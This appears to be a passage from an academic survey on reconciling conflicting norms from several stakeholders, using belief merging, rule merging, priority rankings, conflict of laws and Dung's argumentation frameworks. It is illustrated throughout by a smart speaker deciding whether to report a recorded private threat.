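Most authors use the Hamming distance, which counts the propositions on which two worlds differ, to measure how far a possible world is from a single agent's submission. If the submission leaves some propositions open, the operator measures the distance to the nearest world that fits it. The operator can then add up the distances for all the agents, which makes it a majority operator, or take the largest distance, which measures how unhappy the unhappiest agent is.

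Four worlds satisfy the constraint. For each world, the table gives the distance to one agent of each kind, the sum of the distances to all seven agents, and the largest distance.

| World (*p*, *q*, *r*) | To each of the three agents who accept all | To each of the two who accept only *p* | To each of the two who accept only *q* | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
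| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 3 |

The sum operator picks the world with a total of 8, so the speaker must report the recording. Without the constraint, it would pick the inconsistent majority view (yes, yes, no), with a total of 7. Comparing worlds by their largest distance rules out only the last world and leaves the other three tied. Leximax, a finer operator, breaks such ties by sorting each world's distances from largest to smallest and comparing the lists place by place. The list for (yes, yes, yes) has four 2s and then three 0s, while the lists for the next two worlds have five 2s, so under leximax the speaker must also report.

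Gabriella Pigozzi first applied merging to the discursive dilemma in 2006. For the three judges in the doctrinal paradox, the sum operator avoids the inconsistent majority view but doesn't produce a verdict. The judges' three positions tie, each with a total distance of 4, so the court needs another rule to choose between them. The speaker avoids this tie only because three agents accept everything and two hold each of the other positions. If two agents held each position, all three positions would tie.

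Merging places fewer requirements on the agents than judgment aggregation does. They need not answer a fixed list of questions, they can leave points open, and they can submit a view that violates the constraint. If an agent submitted (yes, yes, no), the operator could not return that view as the result, but it would still take the distance to it into account.

However, the choice of distance can change the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected in 2012 that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. If one agent accepts *p* and *q* and another accepts only *q*, they also disagree about *r*, but only because they disagree about *p*. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other. The distance between these two agents is then 1 instead of 2.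 In the court example, the position that the defendant is liable now has a total distance of 2, while each of the other judges' positions has 3, so the tie disappears and the defendant loses.

The two distances can also give opposite results. Suppose that only one of the seven agents accepts both *p* and *q*, while three accept only *p* and three accept only *q*. Both premises still pass by four votes to three. By Hamming distance, reporting has a total of 12, against 8 for either position that accepts a single premise, so the speaker stays silent. By the distance of Duddy and Piggins, reporting has a total of 6 against 7, so the speaker calls in a report that six of the seven agents oppose. Another measure, the drastic distance, is 0 for identical positions and 1 for all others. With it, agents cannot gain by lying, which the Hamming distance does not guarantee, but it treats slight and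 total disagreement alike. The sum operator then picks the position that most agents hold, as long as each agent submits a complete position that satisfies the constraint. The postulates do not determine which distance is right.

### Merging goals and rankings

Merging preferences requires no new method if the agents can write them as goals. Ally's goal is the formula "restaurant and cinema", and Charles's is "no restaurant and no cinema". Going to both places is at distance 0 from Ally's and Brian's goals and 2 from Charles's, for a sum of 2. Going to only one is at distance 1 from each goal, so the sum rises to 3, but the largest distance falls from 2 to 1.

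Bloch and colleagues describe the same compromise as a gradual widening of each goal. At the start, Ally accepts one world and Charles accepts another. If everyone also accepts the worlds that differ from their goal in one respect, Ally and Brian accept any world with at least one outing, and Charles accepts any world with at most one. All three then accept the worlds with exactly one outing. Merging by the largest distance amounts to widening all the goals at the same pace until they first overlap.

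Distances from a goal can also stand in for a ranking. The goal "alert the household and don't call the police" puts alerting the household at distance 0, silence at 1 and calling the police at 2, which matches the user's ranking. But four of the 23 voters in the earlier example ranked the household first, the police second and silence last, and no formula made from these two propositions gives that order. If alerting the household meets a goal completely, silence is at most one step away, because it differs from alerting the household in only one proposition. Calling the police would then need a distance between 0 and 1, but distances that count propositions are whole numbers. Some operators attach weights to goals to get around this.

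The agents can also submit whole rankings as sets of pairwise judgments, with transitivity as the constraint. The sum operator then gives the same result as the Kemeny rule, a voting rule from 1959 that picks the ranking that disagrees least often with the voters' pairwise comparisons. For the 23 voters, the best ranking puts the police first, silence second and the household last. It disagrees with the voters on 30 comparisons, and the next best ranking disagrees on 32. The speaker would therefore call the police, as under ranked pairs.

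A midpoint suits some kinds of submission better than others. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of two financial experts, one who expects four shares to rise and one who expects all four to fall. Their arbitration operator returns the result that exactly two will rise, but doesn't specify which. This is the same kind of compromise as a single outing for the three friends, but it is an odd forecast, because neither expert believes it. A midpoint can also be dangerous. Two doctors who propose different treatments should probably choose one of them, because half of each may be unsafe. An older operator by Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf suits such cases better, because it always returns one or both of the original positions. Norms are often like treatments in this way. A procedure for reporting threats may have safeguards that only work together, and a merged procedure that keeps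 half of them could be worse than either stakeholder's own.

### Norms are not statements of fact

The method runs into a more basic difficulty when agents submit conditional norms instead of the judgments and goals considered so far. Suppose one stakeholder submits *threat → report* and another submits *private → don't report*. If we read these norms as material conditionals, the "if" statements of classical logic, they are consistent. For example, both are true of any conversation that is not a threat and that nobody reports.

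If a conversation were both a threat and private, however, one of the conditionals would have to be false, so together they imply that no threat is private. Neither stakeholder said this, and it is a claim about conversations rather than about what anyone should do. But because the norms are consistent, IC2 requires the group to adopt both and everything they imply. When the speaker records a threat, it has to infer that the conversation wasn't private. A person would recognise a dilemma, but the merging operator has no inconsistency to resolve.

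Standard deontic logic still implies that there are no private threats, even if we put an obligation operator into the conclusions. If a threat makes reporting obligatory and privacy makes not reporting obligatory, a private threat would make both obligatory, which axiom D forbids.

One could instead add the facts to the integrity constraint, so that every allowed world contains a private threat. The norms then conflict, and two worlds remain, one with a report and one without. Each breaks one norm and is at distance 1 from the stakeholder who submitted that norm, so they tie. If four agents had submitted the reporting norm and three the privacy norm, the sum operator would select the world with a report by 4 to 3. A vote on the verdict would give the same result, and merging was supposed to improve on such a vote. The group would also have to merge again for each new set of facts, and would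 never have a common set of norms.

These problems come from the material conditional, not from trying to keep as much as possible. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) says that classical logic doesn't suitably capture the patterns of normative reasoning. The obvious remedy is to merge the norms directly, without first translating them into material conditionals.

### Merging rules

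In *Merging Rules*, Booth, Kaci and van der Torre treat a rule as a pair of a condition and a conclusion. They follow input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. In its simplest version, one takes the facts and everything that follows from them, collects the conclusion of every rule whose condition is among these, and adds whatever follows from those conclusions. The facts are the input and the obligations are the output. The logic doesn't allow reasoning backwards from an obligation to a fact, so the two norms no longer imply that private threats don't exist.

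Since rules are neither true nor false, one has to define what it means for them to be consistent. Booth and colleagues distinguish two notions:

- A set of rules is weakly consistent if, for each rule, the output is consistent when that rule's condition is the only input.
- It is strongly consistent if the output is consistent for every consistent input.

The reporting and privacy norms are weakly consistent. If we know only that there is a threat, the only obligation is to report it, and if we know only that the conversation is private, the only obligation is not to report it. But the norms aren't strongly consistent, because a threat made in a private conversation triggers both obligations. Testing for strong consistency reveals this dilemma, which was missed when the norms were written as material conditionals. The standard is demanding, because two rules with opposite conclusions fail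 it even if their conditions never occur together in practice. According to Booth and colleagues, people who write regulations for institutions sometimes apply it.

Given a notion of consistency, one can form maximal consistent subsets of a set of rules. Booth and colleagues use operators that select some of these subsets and keep only the rules that all the selected ones share. They prove that three properties define this family of operators. The result is consistent, it contains only original rules, and for every original rule left out, some consistent set of original rules contains the whole result but would become inconsistent if that rule were added.

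For the speaker, one maximal subset contains only the reporting norm and the other only the privacy norm. If the operator selects both subsets, it drops both norms, because the subsets have no norm in common. The speaker then has no duty to report even a threat that someone shouts in the street. If the operator selects one subset, it keeps one stakeholder's norm unchanged and drops the other's, even in the many cases where the two didn't conflict. The three properties don't determine which subset to select.

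Booth and colleagues also adapt two operators from possibilistic logic, in which formulas have degrees of priority. Their "max" operator takes one rule from each stakeholder, joins the two conditions with "and" and joins the conclusions with "or". For the speaker, the result is "if the conversation is a threat and private, report it or don't", which rules out nothing. Even when the conclusions are compatible, the operator weakens the norms greatly. Merging "if there is a threat, call the police" with "if the conversation is private, alert the household" gives "if it is a private threat, call the police or alert the household", so the speaker no longer has to do anything about a threat that isn't private.

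The "min" operator keeps whole rules. It first sorts each stakeholder's rules into tiers. To do this, it applies all the rules to each rule's condition in turn, and if the output is consistent with that condition, the rule goes into the lowest tier. It then removes these rules and repeats the procedure on the rest to fill the higher tiers. To merge two stakeholders' rules, it combines their tiers from the top down and stops before adding a tier that would make the combined set impossible to sort, which happens when every remaining rule leads to a contradiction in its own case. The reporting and privacy norms can be sorted together because neither leads to a contradiction when only its own condition holds. The min operator therefore keeps both, and they still conflict when the speaker records a private threat.

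The sorting procedure is useful because it gives exceptions priority over general norms. Suppose a manufacturer has a general norm against reporting conversations and a special norm that threats must be reported. The general norm goes into the lower tier because it causes no contradiction by itself. The special norm conflicts with the general norm when there is a threat, so it goes into the higher tier and takes priority.

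But Booth and colleagues point out that the procedure sorts a very different pair of norms in the same way. Suppose the speaker must not record without permission, and must delete any recording it does make without permission. Once it has made such a recording, the prohibition is inconsistent with the facts, so the norm about deletion goes into the higher tier. That norm covers what to do after a violation and is not an exception to the prohibition, which still applies. A merging method that treated it as an exception could allow recording without permission, provided the speaker deletes the result.

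One variant that Booth and colleagues list avoids this confusion by checking only whether the obligations are consistent with each other, not whether they are also consistent with the facts. The obligations not to record and to delete a recording don't contradict each other, at least if one treats them as separate propositions, so both norms go into one tier. The obligations to report and not to report do contradict each other, so the exception still goes into a higher tier. The method that suits beliefs therefore doesn't suit norms, because a belief that contradicts the facts is mistaken, while a norm that does so has only been broken.

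### Merging regulations and revising norms

Other work starts from actual regulations. Organisations that cooperate may each have rules about who may see which documents, and an employee may be subject to more than one set. Frédéric Cuppens, Laurence Cholvy and colleagues analysed a practical example in *Merging Security Policies* (1998) and returned to it in *Merging regulations* (2001). In related work, Cholvy and Cuppens attach norms to roles. Each role has its own obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and a conflict arises when one person has several roles whose norms disagree in the same situation. Attaching norms to roles makes the source of a conflict easier to find, but resolving the conflict may still require giving some roles priority over others.

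Even a consistent merged regulation can be incomplete, meaning that it leaves open what to do in a situation it should cover. Garion, Roussel and Cholvy examine the consistency and completeness of regulations, using policies on the exchange of information, and propose a way to fill gaps without creating new conflicts. Methods that delete norms need something like this, because they tend to leave gaps when they restore consistency. Deleting both of the speaker's norms, for example, removes the contradiction but leaves the speaker with no instructions about threats.

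Revising a norm often does less damage than deleting it. *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions* (Li, 2014) develops a method that changes only parts of norms. An institution here is a set of norms that governs agents in a computer system. Institutions can cooperate by governing the same agents side by side, by interacting so that an event in one affects another, or by merging into one.

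Li writes the norms in a language for describing institutions, and a program translates them into a form that a logic solver can process. The solver looks for sequences of events that lead to a conflict, such as one institution permitting or requiring an action that another prohibits. Each conflict becomes a negative example, an outcome that the revised norms must not produce. A learning program then uses inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit given examples, to search for the smallest revision of the norms that excludes these outcomes. In one of Li's case studies, the institutions are Facebook, EU privacy law and US surveillance law.

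For the speaker, the negative example would be a private threat that it must both report and not report. A small revision would change the privacy norm to "if the conversation is private and not a threat, don't report it". Both norms would still apply wherever they didn't conflict, and the speaker would report private threats. None of the operators for merging rules produces this result, because they select whole rules or weaken them in a fixed way. The revision is also easy to explain to the stakeholder who wrote the original norm, because it shows exactly which cases the norm no longer covers.

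Counting changes to the text of a norm makes the result depend on wording again, as it did with maximal consistent subsets. A stakeholder's norm may be harder to revise if it has many clauses than if it is a single sentence. The smallest revision may also not be a sensible one. If the only private threat among the examples was recorded on a Tuesday, an exception for Tuesdays might be as short as one for threats, and the program could add either unless somebody limits the conditions it may use.

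Pigozzi and van der Torre still list merging normative systems among fifteen challenges for the logic of multiagent systems, separately from revising a single one. Revision assumes that the norm to be changed is already known, but stakeholders who merge their norms may disagree about which one that is. One could equally well revise the reporting norm to "if the conversation is a threat and not private, report it". This also adds a single condition and removes the conflict, but the speaker would not report the planned killings. Li's method revises the norms of institutions that somebody has selected for revision, so a person or another rule must already have determined whose norms may change.

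## Ranking norms and the authorities behind them

Courts often have to decide which of two conflicting norms gives way, and they rarely do it by counting supporters or looking for a midpoint. They ask which norm takes precedence. Lawyers have three principles for this:

- **Higher authority** (*lex superior*): a norm from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, as a constitution prevails over a statute.
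- **Later enactment** (*lex posterior*): a newer norm prevails over an older one.
- **Greater specificity** (*lex specialis*): a norm for a narrow class of cases prevails over a more general norm.

Designers of multi-agent software commonly use the same principles, according to *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024).

The main advantage of this approach is that the ranking exists before the case arises, so nobody can adjust it to get a particular result. The losing norm stays in force wherever it doesn't conflict with a higher one, and the winning norm applies as written, without the compromises that merging can produce. A ranking also settles what happens when one authority permits what another forbids. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, recall Eugenio Bulygin's observation that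 if a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. If the law permits people to delete their own recordings, for example, the speaker's manufacturer can't take that permission away in its terms of use.

The three principles can conflict. Suppose a country passed a law in 2015 forbidding devices in therapists' offices from passing on what they record, and another in 2025 requiring all devices to report threats. If a client threatens someone during a session, the 2015 law takes precedence by specificity, but the 2025 law takes precedence by date. Authority usually comes before both date and specificity, so a detailed local by-law doesn't override a constitution. But those two have no fixed order. Courts often presume that a later general law leaves earlier specific laws in force, though the legislature may have meant to replace them.

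Specificity may also fail to rank two norms. *An argumentation framework in default logic* (Prakken, 1993) discusses a definition by David Poole, under which argument A is more specific than argument B if there is a possible situation in which B applies and A does not. The norms *threat → report* and *private → don't report* can each apply without the other, so each is more specific than the other by this definition, and neither takes priority.

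### Hierarchies of regulations

In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) ask what a legal code gains from a partial ordering of its norms, which may leave some pairs unranked. They apply this ordering to two problems.

One problem is derogation, the removal of something from the code. Suppose a legislature wants to repeal the duty to report recordings of a certain kind, but no single provision states this duty. It follows from two provisions together, one classifying such recordings as threats and the other requiring that threats be reported. Removing either provision is enough, so the decision to repeal the duty doesn't determine what remains in the code. Each way of removing as little as possible leaves a different remainder. The ordering of the norms yields an ordering of the remainders, which can pick out one of them.

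The other problem is a code that contradicts itself. Here the ordering determines which conclusions one can still draw, a process that Alchourrón and Makinson call delivery. They prove that for a finite inconsistent code, derogating and then selecting a remainder is exactly as powerful as delivery. In this setting, the same ordering can be used both to repeal a norm and to resolve a contradiction, which lawyers generally regard as quite different activities. The paper also supplied the first ideas for the modern theory of belief revision.

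Several methods turn a ranking of norms into a ranking of sets of norms. According to Prakken, the methods in this tradition all compare sets by their lowest-ranking members, so a set ranks low if it keeps a very weak norm instead of a stronger one.

### Preferred subtheories, step by step

Brewka (1989), in *Preferred Subtheories*, builds the sets from the top down instead. One starts with the highest rank and adds as many of its formulas as consistency allows, then does the same with the next rank, and so on. Suppose that the law ranks above the manufacturer and the manufacturer above the user, and that they submit five norms:

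| Rank | Source | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | If a recording contains a threat, keep it. |
| 2 | Manufacturer | If a recording contains a threat, report it to the police. |
| 2 | Manufacturer | If a conversation is private, don't report it to the police. |
| 3 | User | If a conversation is private, delete the recording. |
| 3 | User | If a recording contains a threat, alert the household. |

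The speaker has recorded a threat in a private conversation. The merged norms led the speaker to deny that the threat was private. Here the facts rank above all the norms, so no norm can lead to that denial.

1. The speaker starts with the facts and adds the legal norm. It must keep the recording.
2. Each of the manufacturer's norms is consistent with this, but they conflict with each other. The set splits in two. One copy contains the norm for reporting and the other contains the norm against it.
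3. The user's norm about deletion conflicts with the legal norm, so it stays out of both copies. The norm about the household conflicts with nothing and goes into both.

There are now two preferred subtheories. Under both, the speaker must keep the recording and alert the household, but they differ about the police. Without the ranking, there would be four maximal consistent subsets, and alerting the household would be the only duty common to all four.

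The tie remains because both norms come from the same source. If one is newer, the manufacturer could let later norms override earlier ones of the same rank. Otherwise the speaker can follow either subtheory, or accept only what both require.

Even a cautious reasoner may need to know whether reporting is permitted, because other norms can depend on it. For example, a norm might require manufacturers to set up a police contact for any device that may report threats. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins consider three ways to treat an unresolved conflict: both actions are permitted, neither is, or the question has no answer. They argue that only the first suits law. If neither action were permitted, people would break the law whatever they did. The question can't be left unanswered either, because a judge generally can't refuse to decide whether the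 further norm applies.

Courts don't always need to rank conflicting obligations, however. Governatori and Mullins describe a shipping company that planned to use two ships for two contracts. One ship sank, and the company could no longer fulfil both contracts. Both obligations remained in force, and the court ordered the company to pay damages for the one it broke. Even if a ranking tells a speaker which obligation to meet, the other stakeholder may still have a claim.

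*Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories* lists judgment aggregation and voting among the many uses of Brewka's method outside law. Ranked pairs, the voting rule that put the police first for the 23 voters, has the same structure. It accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Its priorities come from the number of voters instead of from an authority.

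### The professor who snores

Prakken objects that a ranking can settle the wrong conflict. For example, one section of a university's library regulation allows removing people who misbehave, and another forbids removing professors. A lower-ranking regulation of the law faculty classifies snoring as misbehaviour. Bob, a professor, is snoring in the library.

Brewka's method first adds the facts about Bob, then both university norms. These are consistent with each other, because nothing so far implies that Bob is misbehaving. The faculty's norm would create a contradiction, so the method leaves it out. It follows that Bob can stay, and even that he isn't misbehaving, since otherwise he could be removed. Comparing the subsets by their lowest-ranking members gives the same answer.

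Prakken thinks nobody would dispute that Bob is misbehaving. The conflict is between the two university norms, which have equal rank, so it should remain unresolved. One could get this answer by giving the snoring norm a higher rank, but Prakken replies that lawyers set a general hierarchy first and then apply it to individual conflicts, so changing it to get the right result for Bob would defeat its purpose.

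In the terms used here, the snoring norm is constitutive, and the other two are a permissive and a regulative norm. The same error could occur with the speaker. If two legal norms conflict only once the manufacturer's norms classify the company as doing business in Norway, the method would reject the classification to keep the legal norms. Applying all the constitutive norms first, as Liao and colleagues do, would avoid this. Prakken's more general remedy is to compare arguments one step at a time, so that a norm needed only for an intermediate conclusion plays no part in a later conflict.

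### Ranking the agents behind preferences

A ranking of agents can also be used to combine their preferences. Hajnal Andréka, Mark Ryan and Pierre-Yves Schobbens study the general form of this method in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002). Their priority operators generalise the lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

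Suppose the law has priority over the user. The group then holds that *x* is at least as good as *y* if either of two conditions is met:

- The law and the user both hold that *x* is at least as good as *y*.
- The law strictly prefers *x* to *y*.

A strict preference of the higher agent can therefore make up for an objection from the lower one. Suppose the law prefers calling the police to both alternatives and is indifferent between those, while the user ranks alerting the household first, silence second and the police last. The result depends on who has priority:

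| Priority | Combined ranking |
|---|---|
| Law over user | police, then household, then silence |
| User over law | household, then silence, then police |
| Equal | household above silence, police not comparable with either |

If the law has priority, the user still decides between alerting the household and staying silent. If the user has priority, the law's ranking has no effect, because the user's ranking has no ties. If they have equal priority, the group accepts only the comparisons that both agents accept, so it has no view on the police.

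Two operators are enough to express any such arrangement. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens call them *but*, which gives one relation priority over another, and *on the other hand*, which gives them equal priority. One could combine the manufacturer's and the user's preferences with *on the other hand*, then use *but* to give the law priority over the result.

The rule treats indifference and incomparability differently. If the law is indifferent between alerting the household and staying silent, the user decides. If the two options are incomparable under the law, meaning that it ranks neither as at least as good as the other, they are incomparable for the group too. Where a legislature hasn't addressed a matter, someone who writes down its preferences must therefore decide whether to record indifference, which lets others decide, or incomparability, which prevents them from deciding.

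Agents can be ranked by reliability rather than legal authority. Velázquez-Quesada does this in a model of deliberation where all agents announce their preferences at the same time and then each updates their own by the lexicographic method.

### What singles out the lexicographic rule

Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens prove that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to those in Arrow's theorem, which leaves only dictatorships. *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007), which builds on their analysis, proves a related theorem for two orderings, using conditions of its own:

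- **Permutation invariance.** The rule treats all options alike, so renaming them doesn't affect the result.
- **Locality.** The group's view of two options depends only on how the agents compare those two. This is a strong form of Arrow's independence condition.
- **Abstentions.** If one agent is indifferent between two options, the other agent's view becomes the group's.
- **Closed agenda.** The group's view of two options is always the view of one of the agents.
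- **Overruling.** If one agent's view prevails over the other's in one disagreement where neither is indifferent, it prevails in all of them.

Only a lexicographic rule meets all five conditions. Permutation invariance and locality make it possible to write any candidate rule as a small table. An agent can prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent or find them incomparable, so two agents give sixteen combinations. The closed agenda condition settles the cases where they agree, and the abstentions condition settles the cases where one is indifferent. If they prefer opposite options, closed agenda requires one of them to win. The overruling condition then requires that agent to win the remaining cases too.

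These conditions differ from Arrow's in two main ways. Arrow requires the group to compare every pair of options, while these conditions let it leave some pairs incomparable. Arrow's theorem is also usually seen as a negative result because a dictator is unacceptable, whereas overruling assumes a fixed hierarchy. The 2007 note concedes that this goes against the spirit of democracy.

A second theorem in the note replaces closed agenda with two weaker conditions. If the agents agree, the group must agree with them, and if an agent moves closer to the group's view, that view must not change. The only additional rule these conditions allow is the equal-priority rule. So two agents with opposite preferences must have either a fixed hierarchy or no joint view of the options they disagree about. This is a strong argument for ranking if a decision can't wait, though someone who rejects overruling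 can accept having no joint view instead.

### Letting the case decide whose norms apply

A household may want the fire brigade's instructions to take precedence over its own rules only during a fire. This requires a case-dependent ranking instead of a fixed one, which means having conditional norms about precedence, such as "if there is a fire, the fire brigade's norms come first". The Jiminy advisor, for example, uses its own norms to choose between stakeholders in different situations.

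Lawyers have long worked with such norms in cases that involve several countries, where each country's rules on conflict of laws determine which country's law applies. No country's law outranks another's in general, and the choice depends on facts such as a person's citizenship or the location of a house. In 2023, van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues modelled this reasoning in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System*.

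Their main example concerns Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France, gave up Hungarian citizenship for French, and left a house behind in Hungary. After Farkas died, a sibling began proceedings before a Hungarian notary in the hope of inheriting the house. In the model, Hungarian law gives the house to the siblings and French law gives it to the spouse. The notary reasons as follows:

1. Under Hungary's rules on conflict of laws, the law of the dead person's citizenship applies. This gives the notary a provisional licence to apply French inheritance law.
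2. Hungary doesn't normally follow any further referral by the other country, but it makes an exception for a referral back to Hungary. Lawyers call such a referral *renvoi*.
3. Under France's rules, the law of the place where the house stands applies, which is Hungarian law. This cancels the licence to apply French law.
4. The notary applies Hungarian inheritance law, and the siblings inherit.

Countries could refer a case to each other forever, so the model stops when it reaches a country whose referral rules it has already used. The search always ends because there are finitely many countries and each has exactly one referral rule for each situation. A country can also limit the number of referrals it follows, with or without an exception for referrals back to itself.

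A party who can sue in several countries may look for the one that leads to the best result, which is called forum shopping. Van Berkel and colleagues give an abstract example with three countries, which one can imagine as a dispute over faulty goods. All three countries require the seller to refund the price. Country 2 also requires compensation, country 1 forbids it, and country 3 has no norm about it. Country 1 refers such cases to country 2, country 2 to country 3, and country 3 to country 1. Countries 1 and 3 stop after two referrals, while country 2 accepts a case that comes back to it.

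| Where the buyer sues | Referrals | Law that applies | Compensation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 | Country 3 | no |
| Country 2 | 2 → 3 → 1 → 2 | Country 2 | yes |
| Country 3 | 3 → 1 → 2 | Country 2 | yes |

The buyer gets a refund in any case, but should avoid country 1 to get compensation too. Country 1's ban on compensation never applies, even if the buyer sues there.

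Stakeholders in a device could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer's terms refer questions about recordings to the law, and the law refers them back to the terms. If the speaker stops when it returns to its starting point, it applies whichever norms it started from, so each stakeholder would want the reasoning to begin with its own.

The model assumes that each country's referral rules never conflict with each other, which is an optimistic assumption about legislation. It also leaves out the public order exception, which lets a court apply its own country's law when foreign law would produce an outrageous result. Van Berkel and colleagues plan to add this exception. Any device that follows referrals from one stakeholder to another would probably need a similar safeguard.

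### Keeping up with a stream of norms

The methods so far take all the norms at once, but people add exceptions and change their minds. Olson and colleagues' Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus is a logic for norms that arrive one after another. It records what someone said and when, and derives what they now believe from that record. A later statement can block some of these inferences without anyone rewriting the earlier statement. Li's method instead revises the norms themselves, and Olson and colleagues argue that a long chain of such edits is hard to maintain.

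A duty extends to more general actions, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. A prohibition instead extends to more specific actions, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables either.

Suppose your sister says "don't cook vegetables" and later says "you must help cook vegetables". The later duty makes an exception to the ban, so you must help with the vegetables, but you still must not cook peppers except when helping. If she says these in the reverse order, the general ban cancels the earlier duty completely.

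Olson and colleagues conclude that a norm doesn't take priority over another by being more specific. If your sister says that you must cook on Monday and that you can't cook vegetables in the morning, the ban on vegetables holds whichever statement came first. This is because you can obey both norms by cooking something else, not because the ban is more specific. When two norms do conflict, their logic gives priority to the one enacted later.

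This seems right for a sister in a kitchen but less so for legislation. Governatori and Mullins consider one norm that forbids camping at any time and another that permits it on a Tuesday. They let the more specific permission stand and don't consider the dates. Under the calculus, the permission would lapse if the ban came later. A person who says "no camping" probably means to withdraw last week's permission, but a legislature may have forgotten one permission among thousands of provisions. The weight the date deserves therefore depends on how likely it is that whoever issued the later norm had the earlier one in mind.

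The calculus also covers only one agent's or institution's norms, and Olson and colleagues leave combining several to future work. If every stakeholder's norms went into a single stream, whoever added a norm last would prevail, so a manufacturer could override the law with a software update.

### Dictators and disputes about the ranking

Under a lexicographic rule, the highest-ranked agent is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Ranking norms by their source has a similar effect, since even a trivial norm from the top source defeats every lower norm that conflicts with it. If the law ranks first, a rule about the wording of a warning label could override a user's norm that protects someone's life, because the ranking does not account for how much is at stake.

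One reply is that the highest source often has no view, and lower sources then decide. This worked when the law was indifferent between silence and alerting the household. But the lower agents can decide only what the top agent leaves open, so they have no influence when the top agent has a complete ranking.

A better reply is to divide authority by subject. The law might take precedence on data protection, the manufacturer on electrical safety and the user on who in the household gets an alert, so none of them would prevail on every subject. Dividing authority this way breaks permutation invariance, because the result then depends on which options the agents disagree about, so the theorem about the lexicographic rule doesn't rule it out.

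However, the subjects have to be separate enough to avoid a cycle. Suppose the user decides between alerting the household and calling the police, the law between calling the police and staying silent, and the manufacturer between staying silent and alerting the household. If the user picks the household, the law picks the police and the manufacturer picks silence, each option loses to another, and the speaker faces Condorcet's cycle again. It is safer to give each authority a separate question, such as whether to call the police or whether to alert the household, provided that any combination of answers is feasible. A private threat is difficult because it belongs to both privacy and public safety, and the division doesn't determine which authority should prevail.

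Stakeholders may also reject the ranking itself. A manufacturer and a privacy regulator could agree on every fact but disagree about whose norms come first. Defenders of ranking can answer that precedence is open to argument. A lawyer can argue that a council had no power to pass a by-law, or that a supposedly special norm doesn't cover the case. In the model of van Berkel and colleagues, the claim that French law applies is the conclusion of an argument, and the referral back to Hungary defeats it. A ranking can also change over time. *Modal Logic for Belief and Preference Change* (Girard 2008) includes "agent promotion" among the actions in a logic of changing preferences.

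Arguments about precedence appeal to further norms, which can also conflict. Legal systems stop this regress by giving some court the final word. The Hungarian notary could start from Hungary's rules on conflict of laws because the sibling went to a notary there. A user, a manufacturer and a legislator may have no agreed rules to start from.

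## Weighing the agents' arguments against each other

Stakeholders without an agreed ranking can still give each other reasons. If the manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission, the user can object that this breaches privacy, and someone may answer that objection. We can treat each norm that applies to a case as the basis of an argument. The joint answer is then the set of conclusions whose arguments survive all objections.

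An argument wins if the objections to it fail, regardless of how many agents support it or how much authority its source has. The stakeholders don't need to share a moral theory, since they only submit norms. One stakeholder's argument can also answer an objection to another's, so their norms can support each other even if neither stakeholder intended it. The speaker can use the record of objections and replies to explain why it called the police.

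### Argument graphs

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed the theory on which most of this work builds. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, recalls that Dung summed up the idea with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which argument defeats which. It leaves out the arguments' content, so one can study how objections and replies interact in general.

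Suppose there are three arguments about the speaker's recording:

- Report: The recording contains a threat, so the speaker should report it.
- Film: The voices came from a film, so there is no threat.
- Log: The television's log shows that it was off, so the voices didn't come from a film.

Film defeats Report, but Log defeats Film, so Report survives. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every argument that defeats it, the set contains one that defeats the defeater. A set is admissible if none of its members defeat each other and it defends them all. If it also contains every argument that it defends, it is complete. Dung uses these notions to define several kinds of extension, meaning a set of arguments that one can accept together:

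- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. To find it, accept every argument that nothing defeats, strike out whatever these arguments defeat, and repeat until nothing changes.
- A preferred extension is a complete set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no other complete set contains it.
- A stable extension is a set whose members don't defeat each other but do defeat every argument outside the set.

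Here all three definitions give the set of Log and Report. They can give different results if we change which arguments defeat which. Suppose the film's theme music is audible on the recording. This is evidence that the log is wrong, so Film now defeats Log as well. Every argument is now defeated by another, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one with Log and Report and the other with only Film.

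A cycle of three arguments is worse, because each argument can be defended only by one that it conflicts with. In the earlier example of divided authority, the user preferred the household to the police, the law preferred the police to silence, and the manufacturer preferred silence to the household. These preferences produce such a cycle if the argument for the preferred option in each pair defeats the argument for the other.

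| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log → Film → Report | Log, Report | Log, Report | Log, Report |
| Log ↔ Film → Report | empty | Log, Report; or Film | Log, Report; or Film |
| Household → Police → Silence → Household | empty | empty | none |

The choice of definition therefore matters most when there is a conflict to resolve. *Value-based Argumentation* points out that in a dilemma the grounded extension accepts neither side, while the preferred extensions allow either side but give no reason to choose one over the other. For the smart speaker, Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions, because the grounded extension easily leaves the device with no recommendation and a stable extension may not exist.

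### From norms to arguments

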